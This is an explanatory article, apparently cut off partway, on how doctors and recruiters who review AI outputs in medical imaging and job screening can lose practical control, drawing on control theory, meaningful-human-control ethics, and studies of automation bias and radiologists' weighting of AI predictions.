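# Loss of human control when AI reads medical images and screens job applicants

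## What human control over a delegated decision consists of

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help read x-rays and other scans, and employers use them to sort job applications. In most of these uses, a person still formally makes the decision, such as a doctor who signs the report or a recruiter who sends the rejection. It is harder to tell whether that person could have decided otherwise, because the report or rejection looks the same either way.

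In one hypothetical case, software gives the chest x-ray of a patient with a persistent cough a low score for signs of disease, moves it down the queue and attaches a draft report of a normal chest. Some hours later a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, looks over the x-ray and signs the report. In another, a vendor's model compares a job applicant's résumé with the job posting and labels the applicant "do not recommend". The recruiter, who has several hundred applications for the post, reads those with the better label and confirms the rest as rejections in a batch.

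The radiologist can rewrite the draft or ask for a further scan, but she cannot undo the hours the patient spent in the queue. Her right to rewrite the draft also does not help if there is a faint nodule behind a rib where she did not look. The recruiter can open any application on the list, but nothing prompts him to open this one. Both have *formal authority*, the right on paper to accept, change or reject what the AI proposes. *Practical control* is the actual ability to notice that an output is wrong and to change the outcome. Having a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect, ensures only formal authority.

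How much practical control people keep over a delegated decision depends partly on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility. It lists features of a task that affect how safely it can be delegated, including verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the result) and reversibility (how far its effects can be undone). The paper is about AI agents that delegate tasks to one another and to people, but these features also apply to medical imaging and hiring. X-ray readings are fairly easy to check and correct, since a later scan or biopsy often settles the matter and a hospital can amend a report, though it can't undo the delay. It is harder to check whether rejecting an applicant was a mistake, because the employer never sees the rejected person at work.

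### Setting goals and reaching them

Much of the writing on "loss of control" never defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw. The paper also distinguishes the *entity* that sets a goal, such as a person, a team or a hospital, from the *system* it uses to pursue that goal, which can include staff, machines and rules. It then names four requirements.

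One part of control is the ability to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A radiologist may want to miss as few cancers as possible in a high-risk patient, even if that means more false alarms. If the vendor or the hospital has fixed the score at which the software raises a flag, they have already made part of that choice. For a recruiter, the goal is a description of the person the employer wants, and a recruiter who lets a chatbot write the selection criteria has delegated some of the goal-setting as well as the sorting of applicants.

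Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding, intervening, and then sensing again to see what the intervention did. The radiologist senses through the image, earlier films and the clinical notes, decides whether there is disease, and intervenes by writing the report. The recruiter may sense only a score and a summary. His loop is also incomplete, because he learns how his hires turned out but nothing about the people he turned away. Chin and colleagues add, drawing on 1970s cybernetics, that a good decision-maker needs a model of whatever it is trying to steer. For someone reviewing AI outputs, that includes a model of when the AI fails. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that a radiologist ought to know, for example, that a certain tool will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner.

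Control also requires enough capacity, which Chin and colleagues, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, call "requisite variety". A heating system must have enough power for a blizzard as well as for a mild day, and must check the temperature more than once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. This matters for human review because a radiologist who can find a small nodule in three minutes may have only forty seconds. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, a survey of UK radiology departments, put the national shortfall at 2,313 full-time consultants, and only 19% of the departments' clinical directors thought they had enough for safe and effective care. Employers now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level posts as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial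 Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026). Tomašev and colleagues apply the management term *span of control* to AI, meaning the number of agents one expert can oversee without undue fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

The last requirement is that the goals of an organisation's parts agree with the goals of the whole. A hospital wants correct diagnoses but may judge its radiologists by how quickly they get through their list of images. An employer wants good staff but may judge its recruiters by how many days they take to fill a post. Agreeing with the AI helps radiologists and recruiters meet these targets, whether or not it leads to correct diagnoses or good hires. Overriding the AI can also take more work than agreeing with it. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slowed down acute stroke reporting because the radiologist had to check the output, often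 concluded that it was incorrect, and then had to explain this in the report.

Control in this sense always depends on who holds it and how broad the goal is. A department that installs a triage tool may gain control over its waiting times while each of its radiologists loses some control over individual readings. Chin and colleagues accept trades of this kind, and not every such loss is a harm. The individual reviewer's control matters because hospitals and employers commonly name that reviewer as the safeguard against the AI's mistakes, and those mistakes have to be caught in individual cases.

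People in hospitals and personnel departments can gradually lose control of decisions even when the software works exactly as its makers intended and nobody blocks an override. This happens because they lack the time, the information or the inclination to use their authority. Most discussion of AI and loss of control instead concerns very capable systems that escape, deceive or resist the people who run them.

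### Meaningful human control

A second line of thought about human control started with weapons. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, as Liu and Xu (2025) recount in *Human-controllable AI*, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on the subject. The word "meaningful" was included because militaries could satisfy a demand for human control by placing an operator somewhere in the chain. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, that was too loose because the operator knows only what the system provides, has little time, and can be biased by the way the system presents its information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that the problem is worst where machines work at a pace and scale far beyond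 human abilities. Radiologists and recruiters who work with AI could face the same problems.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a philosophical basis. It drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper turned this account into two conditions on a system made up of people and machines.

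The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. For example, a doctor might note on an x-ray request that the patient's immune system is weak, which makes a slight shadow more worrying than usual. If the software orders the queue by image score alone, the note has no effect, and the arrangement fails to track that reason. Similarly, an applicant might explain that she was out of work for two years because a parent was ill. A fair-minded employer would give that some weight, but a model that marks down gaps and does not take explanations into account cannot.

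The *tracing* condition requires that one can always trace an outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A name on a form is not enough. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to computerised decision support, quotes the fuller wording, under which the system's actions must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or uses it. A hospital might fail to meet this condition because perhaps nobody there or at the vendor has the full understanding. The vendor's engineers understand the model but have never met the patient, while the radiologist knows the patient's history but has little idea what the model does badly.

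These conditions do not correspond exactly to practical control. An automatic system with no reviewer could in principle track the right reasons if its designers had built them in, and a reviewed system can fail to. *Many roads lead to Rome* treats deciding whose reasons count as part of applying the tracking condition. An employer and an applicant, for example, will not always agree about the two-year gap. Liu and Xu report that the concept still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Their own interpretation, that human choices must truly shape the outcome, is the most useful one for review work. If a physician disputes the AI's conclusion, there must be a way to change it, and the changed result must take effect.

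### Where AI enters the two pipelines

An x-ray passes through several stages after it is taken, and AI can be used at each. It can order the *worklist*, the queue of images waiting to be read, so that suspected emergencies come first. It can mark findings, for instance by drawing a box around a possible nodule. It can draft the report, which the radiologist then edits instead of writing. It can also issue the final report on an image that no radiologist has read, which is called *autonomous reporting*.

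How much the radiologist can still decide depends on the stage at which AI is used. AI that orders the worklist affects only how long an image waits to be read, but that wait can be long. More than a million UK imaging studies missed the 28-day reporting target in 2024/25, and the Royal College of Radiologists asks whether prioritisation tools reduce the backlog or merely reorder it. When AI marks an image or drafts a report, the radiologist receives its output with the image and can still compare the two. When AI reports autonomously, no one makes that comparison unless a clinician later doubts the result.

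Recruitment has more stages. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides it into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. In job design, someone defines the responsibilities of the post, and a language model (software that generates text) may now write the advertisement and the criteria. Sourcing is the search for candidates, by advertising or by approaching people directly. In screening, software extracts the contents of résumés and scores them against the post. According to Stanford HAI, the employer's system usually sends the application to a vendor, whose models make predictions, and the employer gets back "recommend" or "do not recommend". At the interview stage, AI can write the questions, summarise the conversation or conduct it. A hiring manager usually still makes the offer, choosing from the candidates who remain.

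The order of these steps varies. *Better Together* (2025) describes a pipeline in which AI interviews applicants before any recruiter has looked at their applications, and the recruiter then uses the AI's interview report to draw up the shortlist. Such an arrangement can work well. In a trial by Jabarian and Henkel, which *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews, a recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to human or AI interviewers, while human recruiters still evaluated applicants and made the hiring decisions. Across the 53,660 applications in the direct comparison, AI interviews led to more offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than human interviews. The trial covered one firm and mainly entry-level service jobs, and it tested AI as a way to gather information for a human decision rather than as a filter.

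In medical imaging, someone eventually reads even the x-rays at the bottom of the worklist, except under autonomous reporting. This is the main difference from hiring, where usually nobody reads an application rejected at screening. Everyone involved later in hiring chooses from a pool that a person or software has already reduced.

### How widely each is in use

UK radiology has the best figures, because every department answered the census. The Royal College of Radiologists announced the results in June 2026 in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains*, reporting that 75% of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. AI helped interpret images in 58% of departments, acquire them in 41%, prioritise them in 26% and draft reports in 11%. The most common use is therefore one in which a radiologist looks at the AI's output and the image side by side.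 AI has not obviously saved time, as 15% of clinical directors whose departments used it reported a heavier workload and 13% a lighter one.

American figures are less complete. By early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices with AI in them, three-quarters for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine, but hospitals may not use a device that has been cleared. Almogati and colleagues surveyed 215 breast radiologists and found that half had an AI tool for cancer detection, according to RT Medical's summary, *What radiologists expected from AI, and what they report*. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians used AI in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, but this covers every specialty and every use in a practice, so it is a poor guide to how many use AI to read images.

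Published figures on AI use in hiring differ so widely that they cannot be measuring the same thing. SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, found in a December 2025 survey for *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Stanford HAI puts the share of US employers that screen applicants with AI at 90%. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, and WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) gives another figure. Part of the gap probably comes from who answered. SHRM's sample includes many small organisations, and AI in human resources was much more common among employers with at least 5,000 staff (60%) than among those with fewer than 100 (33%). Large employers also receive more applications, so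 the share of applications that are processed by an AI system is likely to be well above 27%, though no one appears to have measured it directly.

The surveys conflict most on whether AI rejects applicants without human review, which is the point that matters most for control. In the survey that WICPA reports, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human has reviewed them. In the survey that CPA Practice Advisor reports, only 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and another 19% said that it screens out some candidates by rules that humans have set. Neither figure is strong evidence on its own, and wording may explain some of the difference. A manager whose system rejects everyone without a driving licence could truthfully say both that AI rejects people before a human sees their applications and that humans are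 in charge of the process.

### The accuracy of a reviewed decision

Two standard measures describe how well a reader, human or machine, separates diseased from healthy cases. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases flagged as abnormal, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases passed as normal. Two more measures describe how a reviewer changes the AI's output. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the *introduced-error rate*, e, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer turns into errors. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it, lowers c. *Under-reliance*, giving an AI output less weight than its accuracy deserves, raises e.

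Let a be the AI's accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. Out of N cases the AI is right on aN, and the reviewer leaves a fraction 1 − e of those intact. The AI is wrong on (1 − a)N, and the reviewer repairs a fraction c of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

accuracy after review = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose an AI with accuracy a = 0.95 reads 1,000 chest films, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but changes 2% of its correct readings to wrong ones (both rates are invented for the example). The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors and introduces 19 new ones among the 950 correct readings. That leaves 951 correct readings, so review has raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.1%. The gain is small because correct readings outnumber errors by nineteen to one, so wrongly changing even 2% of them cancels almost all the corrections. Whether a department would do better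 without the reviewer depends on the same two rates.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a harmful change. Suppose that 100 of the films show disease and that the AI has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 96%, which again makes 950 correct readings. The AI flags 122 films, 86 of which show disease. If the reviewer examines only the flagged films and trusts the AI on the rest, the reviewer can change a reading only by dismissing an alarm.

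| | AI correct | Reviewer spoils | Reviewer repairs | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 diseased films | 86 | 19 | 0 | 67 |
| 900 healthy films | 864 | 0 | 20 | 884 |
| All 1,000 films | 950 | 19 | 20 | 951 |

Overall accuracy is still 95.1%, but sensitivity has fallen from 86% to 67%. The remedy is to apply the formula separately to diseased and healthy cases, with a different c and e for each.

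The value of c depends on whether the reviewer and the machine make the same errors, not only on the reviewer's skill. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical case of an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules when radiologists detect 90%, and pointed out that the radiologist will find some of the 5% that the AI missed. If their misses are unrelated, the radiologist finds 90% of the nodules the AI missed, and together they detect 99.5%, provided the radiologist never dismisses a true finding. If the radiologist misses all the same faint nodules as the AI, c for missed nodules is zero and the pair detects no more than the AI alone.

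A department can calculate an upper limit on c without knowing which outputs were wrong. Kottler told the magazine that her team talks to any radiologist who accepts the AI's result 99 times in a hundred when the AI is known to be 95% accurate. Such a radiologist overrides one case in a hundred while the AI errs in five, so the radiologist can correct at most one of those five errors, and c cannot exceed one in five. Accuracy after review is then between 94%, if every override was a mistake, and 96%, if every override was right.

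The correction rate, c, also connects the formula to the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, because it is the product of one probability for each stage: that the reviewer notices the error, that she then decides against the AI, and that her decision takes effect in time. If these are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, c is about 0.5. Formal authority mainly affects the third probability. A rule that gives the reviewer the final say can raise it to 1 without changing the other two.

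The formula treats c and e as fixed, but reviewers may grow less watchful as an AI gets more reliable, so that c falls while a rises. It also assumes that someone can eventually establish the right answer. In radiology this is often possible, at least for a sample of cases. An employer can check only the people it hired, so it has no direct way to count the good applicants whom the AI turned away. If the recruiter opens none of the applications labelled "do not recommend", c for those applicants is zero, and the employer could not discover this from its own records.

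## How radiologists weigh the AI's reading of an x-ray

A radiologist who sees an AI's output beside an image has to reconcile the AI's reading with her own. She can give the AI's reading too much weight (automation bias) or too little (under-reliance), and either mistake reduces her control over the result.

Control, as Chin and colleagues define it, includes reaching one's goals reliably, so a radiologist can lose control by relying on the AI too little as well as too much. If her goal is to find lung cancers early and she dismisses a correct alert about one, she has missed that goal. This loss of control is harder to recognise than automation bias because she is visibly overruling the machine, whereas in automation bias the outcome is the one the software would have produced without her.

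Researchers cannot tell whether a radiologist trusts an AI too much or too little just from how often she agrees with it, because the right amount of trust depends on how accurate the tool is. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports that chest x-ray products from seven manufacturers ranged in sensitivity for lung cancer from 20.8% to 77.8%. A radiologist who switched from the most sensitive product to the least sensitive without changing her habits would trust the new one far too much. To measure either error, researchers need images for which they already know the correct diagnosis.

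### Mammograms that the AI gets wrong

One way to measure automation bias is to show radiologists some images with wrong AI advice and see how often they follow it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with mammograms, or breast x-rays, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The AI's advice was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at all levels of expertise less accurate, according to TechTarget's *Automation Bias May Impair Radiologist Performance on Mammograms*. *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports that the team planned to use eye tracking next to learn more about how radiologists reach decisions with AI.

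*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) summarises an eye-tracking study that a group led from the University of Nottingham has since published in *Radiology*, in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial software from Lunit, which scores regions of the image for suspicion from 0 to 100 and marks those that score 10 or more. The researchers knew from pathology or three years of follow-up which women had cancer, and they deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong.

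| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cases with cancer | 26 | 14 (missed) |
| 20 cases without cancer | 6 | 14 (falsely marked) |

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (ten cancers) in the first round, without AI, and 39% (between five and six) in the second, with AI. The correction rate c for missed cancers was therefore about 0.39. Each reader saw the same images both times, so differences in skill cannot explain the drop in sensitivity, and any memory of the first round should have helped in the second.

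The readers also searched these images a little less. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 *fixations* (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI, against 0.47 without. Taib and his co-authors, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), take this to mean that readers put less effort into the search when the AI had not highlighted the right area, and so left lesions undetected. That is plausible, but a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems small beside the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a lesion and judged it harmless because the software had not marked it. Searching too little would be a failure at the sensing stage of control, while misjudging a lesion would be a failure at the deciding stage, and the two might need different remedies.

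The readers coped better with false alarms. On the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, and their fixations were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds against 0.56). *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when reading it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. Perhaps a score of 35 out of 100 reassured them. In an editorial on the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna credited the readers with good judgement about false marks.

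Readers may instead have become less willing to recall women in the second round, for whatever reason, which would also have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The design can't rule this out, because every reader worked unaided first and with AI second, and no comparison group read the images twice without AI. But it would be surprising if such a general shift explained all of a 32-point fall. The researchers listed other limits: few cases in which the AI correctly flagged nothing, a single AI vendor, and readers who knew mammography well but had little experience of working with AI.

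The researchers concluded from the contrast between misses and false alarms that vendors should set their thresholds to avoid misses, since readers can dismiss a false mark. They added that this should not increase the number of marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict for any given model, because a lower threshold catches more cancers by marking more regions. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides which of the AI's errors the reader will have to catch.

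AI marks can also help radiologists look in the right places. In an experiment described in Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms with and without a different product, Transpara. Their AUC (area under the curve) was 4% higher with AI. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The radiologists spent longer looking at the regions that contained lesions, and RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes this as the AI helping to direct their attention to suspicious areas. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. If marks draw attention, they will help when they are in the right place but may do harm when a cancer is elsewhere.

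### Commercial tools for chest x-rays

Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial AI tools on 1,861 chest x-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients, whereas many experiments use selected cases. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes the 2026 study. Five radiologists with between one and six years of experience looked for infiltrates, fluid around the lung, masses in the middle of the chest, collapsed lung and lung nodules. Each read the cases five times, once unaided and once with each tool, with the cases in random order and 14 days between sessions.

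None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For fluid and for nodules, several radiologist-tool pairings did worse than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives. Three of the five radiologists were faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident.

Automation bias would produce extra false positives like these when a tool marks too much, but the Nottingham readers showed the opposite tendency. The difference may be partly due to experience, since the Munich radiologists had far less, and partly due to the reference standard. That standard consisted of the final clinical reports, with CT findings where available. If the original report had missed a real nodule, a tool that found it would have been counted as wrong, and so would a radiologist who agreed with the tool.

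The rise in confidence also matters for control. In some pairings, the radiologists asked senior colleagues for a second opinion less often when they had AI. This would have been efficient if their accuracy had improved, but it had not, so they gave up a check on their errors. The pattern does not seem limited to chest x-rays. In *Real-world clinical impact of three commercial AI algorithms on musculoskeletal radiography interpretation*, Prucker, Lemke and colleagues found that two readers of bone x-rays became faster and more confident with AI while their accuracy stayed about the same.

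Radiologists may also hurry over films that the AI passes as normal. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a prospective study of 18,680 chest x-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The whole saving came from films that the AI passed as normal, where reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Films with findings took as long as before. This can be a sensible use of time, because most films that an AI passes are normal. But if the AI has missed something on one of them, only the reader is left to catch it.

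### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Reading times and error counts show that AI changes what radiologists do, but not how much weight they give the AI's evidence or how much they should give it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment designed to measure both. The team, three economists and a specialist in medical AI, recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read images remotely for American hospitals. The cases were 324 past patients from Stanford's health system.

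The experiment independently varied whether radiologists saw an AI prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, giving four conditions.

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| Clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest x-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists knew this, because the researchers had explained the model, summarised its accuracy, shown them fifty examples and tested their understanding. For each patient, a radiologist used a slider to report the probability of each abnormality, then said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

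The researchers judged the answers against the assessments of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who reviewed every patient. They counted an abnormality as present if the average probability the five radiologists gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients whose x-rays already look suspicious.

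The researchers used three designs to compare each radiologist's answers under different conditions while keeping the first answer from influencing the second. In one, 159 radiologists worked through the four conditions with different patients in each. In another, 33 radiologists saw the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, another 35 read 50 patients' x-rays without AI and then again with it. The main results were similar in all three.

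CheXpert was accurate enough for radiologists to benefit from its predictions. Its AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, and a hypothetical reader who perfectly combined its predictions with a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's prediction shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4.0%, so the history evidently gives radiologists something that the AI cannot get from the image.

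The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and when they had been unsure themselves. They did worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, and when they had been confident that nothing was there.

A reader who weighs evidence correctly can give a weak prediction little or no weight, so seeing it should not make her worse on average. Economists call such a reader *Bayesian*, after the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence. The radiologists did worse on an identifiable group of cases, so they must have made mistakes in combining the AI's reading with their own.

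### Two errors in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistakes with an equation. It uses odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is not, so that a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more likely that evidence is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to put a weight on each part:

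log [p(ω=1 | A, H) / p(ω=0 | A, H)] = b · log [π(A | ω=1, s) / π(A | ω=0, s)] + d · log [π(ω=1 | H) / π(ω=0 | H)]

Here ω is 1 if the abnormality is present and 0 if it is absent, A is the AI's prediction, and H is everything else the radiologist knows. The left side is the belief p that she reports after seeing both A and H, and π stands for correct probabilities. The last term contains the odds from her own evidence, with weight d, and the term before it contains the AI's likelihood ratio, with weight b. The symbol s is what she takes into account when she judges how much the AI's prediction adds, which is either H or nothing.

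A Bayesian radiologist gives full weight to both the AI's prediction and their own evidence (b = d = 1) and accounts for the overlap between the two (s = H). One possible mistake is to give the AI's prediction less weight than one's own evidence (b < d), a form of under-reliance that the paper calls *automation neglect*. The other, which the paper calls *signal dependence neglect*, is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence (s is empty) even though the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same x-ray.

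An invented example shows how much the second mistake can matter. Suppose 10% of similar patients have the disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, for instance because it came from a blood test, she should multiply her odds by 9 to get 36 to 9, or 80%.

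Now suppose the AI has responded to the same shadow and its score already includes everything she learned from it. Her 4 is then part of the AI's 9, so together they multiply the odds by only 9. The odds become 9 to 9, and the correct probability is 50%. Setting s to H in the equation makes this correction, because the AI's likelihood ratio given what she has already seen is 9/4, and her odds of 4/9 multiplied by 9/4 equal 1. She might recommend treatment at 80% but prefer another scan at 50%.

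Real cases probably fall between these extremes. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial AI with one emergency physician on the chest x-rays of 920 patients who also had a CT scan within four hours. The AI and the physician made partly different errors, and pooling their findings raised sensitivity but lowered specificity. So the AI adds some new information, though less than a separate test would.

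The radiologists in the experiment made both mistakes. The version of the equation that best fits their answers leaves s empty and has b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI less than a third of the weight they gave their own reading. The next table applies these weights to the patient above and to a second invented patient, who also has a prior probability of 10%. For the second patient, the radiologist's own likelihood ratio is 6, and the AI gives a probability of 30%, equivalent to a ratio of about 3.9.

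| Probability of disease | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own reading | 31% | 40% |
| Correct answer if the AI's evidence is independent | 80% | 72% |
| Correct answer if the AI's score already contains hers | 50% | 30% |
| Answer with the weights b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 | 46% | 50% |

If the evidence overlaps fully, the radiologist's mistakes nearly cancel for the first patient. She counts the shadow twice, but she discounts the AI so heavily that she still ends up near 50%. If the evidence is independent, her estimate is far too low. The second patient's case is more troubling because the radiologist's estimate moves in the wrong direction. With full overlap, she should lower it from 40% to 30%, since the AI reads the same shadow more accurately than she does and gives a lower probability of disease. Instead, she notices that 30% is well above the usual 10%,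 treats that as further evidence of disease, and raises her estimate to 50%.

The same thing happened in the experiment. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities on average than radiologists who did not, whereas a Bayesian would have reported lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if d is 1, giving the AI too little weight could not have caused the harm by itself, because a reader who only underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Counting shared evidence twice can make a reader overshoot or move the wrong way, and they estimate that the radiologists were liable to move the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments.

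The equation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance and it relies on a statistical estimate of what a Bayesian would have concluded in each case. They did test some alternative explanations. When the AI was confident that nothing was there, radiologists revised their estimates downwards and their accuracy improved. This counts against the explanation that they revise only upwards because they fear being sued for a miss.

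### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, it may be better to have them or the AI decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues considered a system in which the AI reads every image first, and its prediction determines whether the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides without seeing the prediction, or a radiologist decides with it. For each possible prediction, they calculated which option had the lowest total cost, counting wrong decisions and about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient.

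How many cases the AI should decide depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. Below about $100 per miss, the AI should decide almost all of them, even if radiologists were perfect Bayesians. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to about 51%. In most of those cases they should not see the AI's prediction, because they did better without it when the AI was uncertain. When the AI was confident, it was best left to decide alone. The paper concludes that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

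This unusual division would give the radiologist sole control over about half the cases and none over the rest. The arrangement with the worst results, in which a radiologist looks at the AI's output for every image, is close to how UK radiology departments most commonly use AI.

The result depends on how radiologists behaved in the experiment. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, far more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so training or a better display could in principle reverse the recommendation. The calculation also considers one abnormality at a time, and these figures are for opacities in the lung. It assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew that the AI was handling the easy cases, which the authors acknowledge may be false. CheXpert also had no access to clinical history. A model that could use the history would reduce the radiologist's advantage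 and weaken the case for giving her the uncertain images.

### Why some studies find deference and others resistance

The Nottingham readers seem to have trusted the AI too much, and the 227 radiologists too little. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. The Nottingham result comes from cases that the researchers selected because the AI was wrong, where giving its reading any weight does harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight that radiologists gave the AI across all cases, whether it was right or wrong.

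The same radiologist can show both patterns. Suppose that her own reading puts the probability of cancer at 60%, that she recalls anyone above 50%, and that the AI gives strong evidence against cancer, with a likelihood ratio of 1/9. If she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and her own reading a weight of 0.88, her estimate falls to 45% and she does not recall the patient. If the patient has cancer, her decision will look like automation bias, even though she gave the AI less than a third of the weight she gave her own reading.

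Readers whose sensitivity falls on the cancers an AI misses may still do better with the AI than without it, if it helps them find enough of the others. Suppose that an AI misses 10 cancers in every 100 and that a reader's sensitivity on those 10 drops by 32 points, as in Nottingham. On average, she misses 3.2 cancers that she would have found alone. If the AI raises her sensitivity on the other 90 by four points, she finds 3.6 more of those, so she finds slightly more cancers overall.

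The mix of cases affects the result in other ways too. In the Nottingham test set, the AI was right on only 32 of the 60 cases, and two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a screening programme. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Enriching a test set in this way is the only practical way to observe enough errors, and it does not by itself make readers more likely to follow each one. It may even make them less likely to, if they notice how often the AI is wrong. But it makes the total score almost useless for predicting results in practice. The share of borderline images among ordinary cases also matters, because those are the images on which AI did harm in the experiment with 227 radiologists.

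The form of the AI's advice probably affects how radiologists weigh it. Lunit's software marks only suspicious regions, while CheXpert always gave a probability. A reader can inspect a mark and reject it, but an unmarked image gives her no particular place to check. This may be why the Nottingham readers were less swayed by false alarms than by misses.

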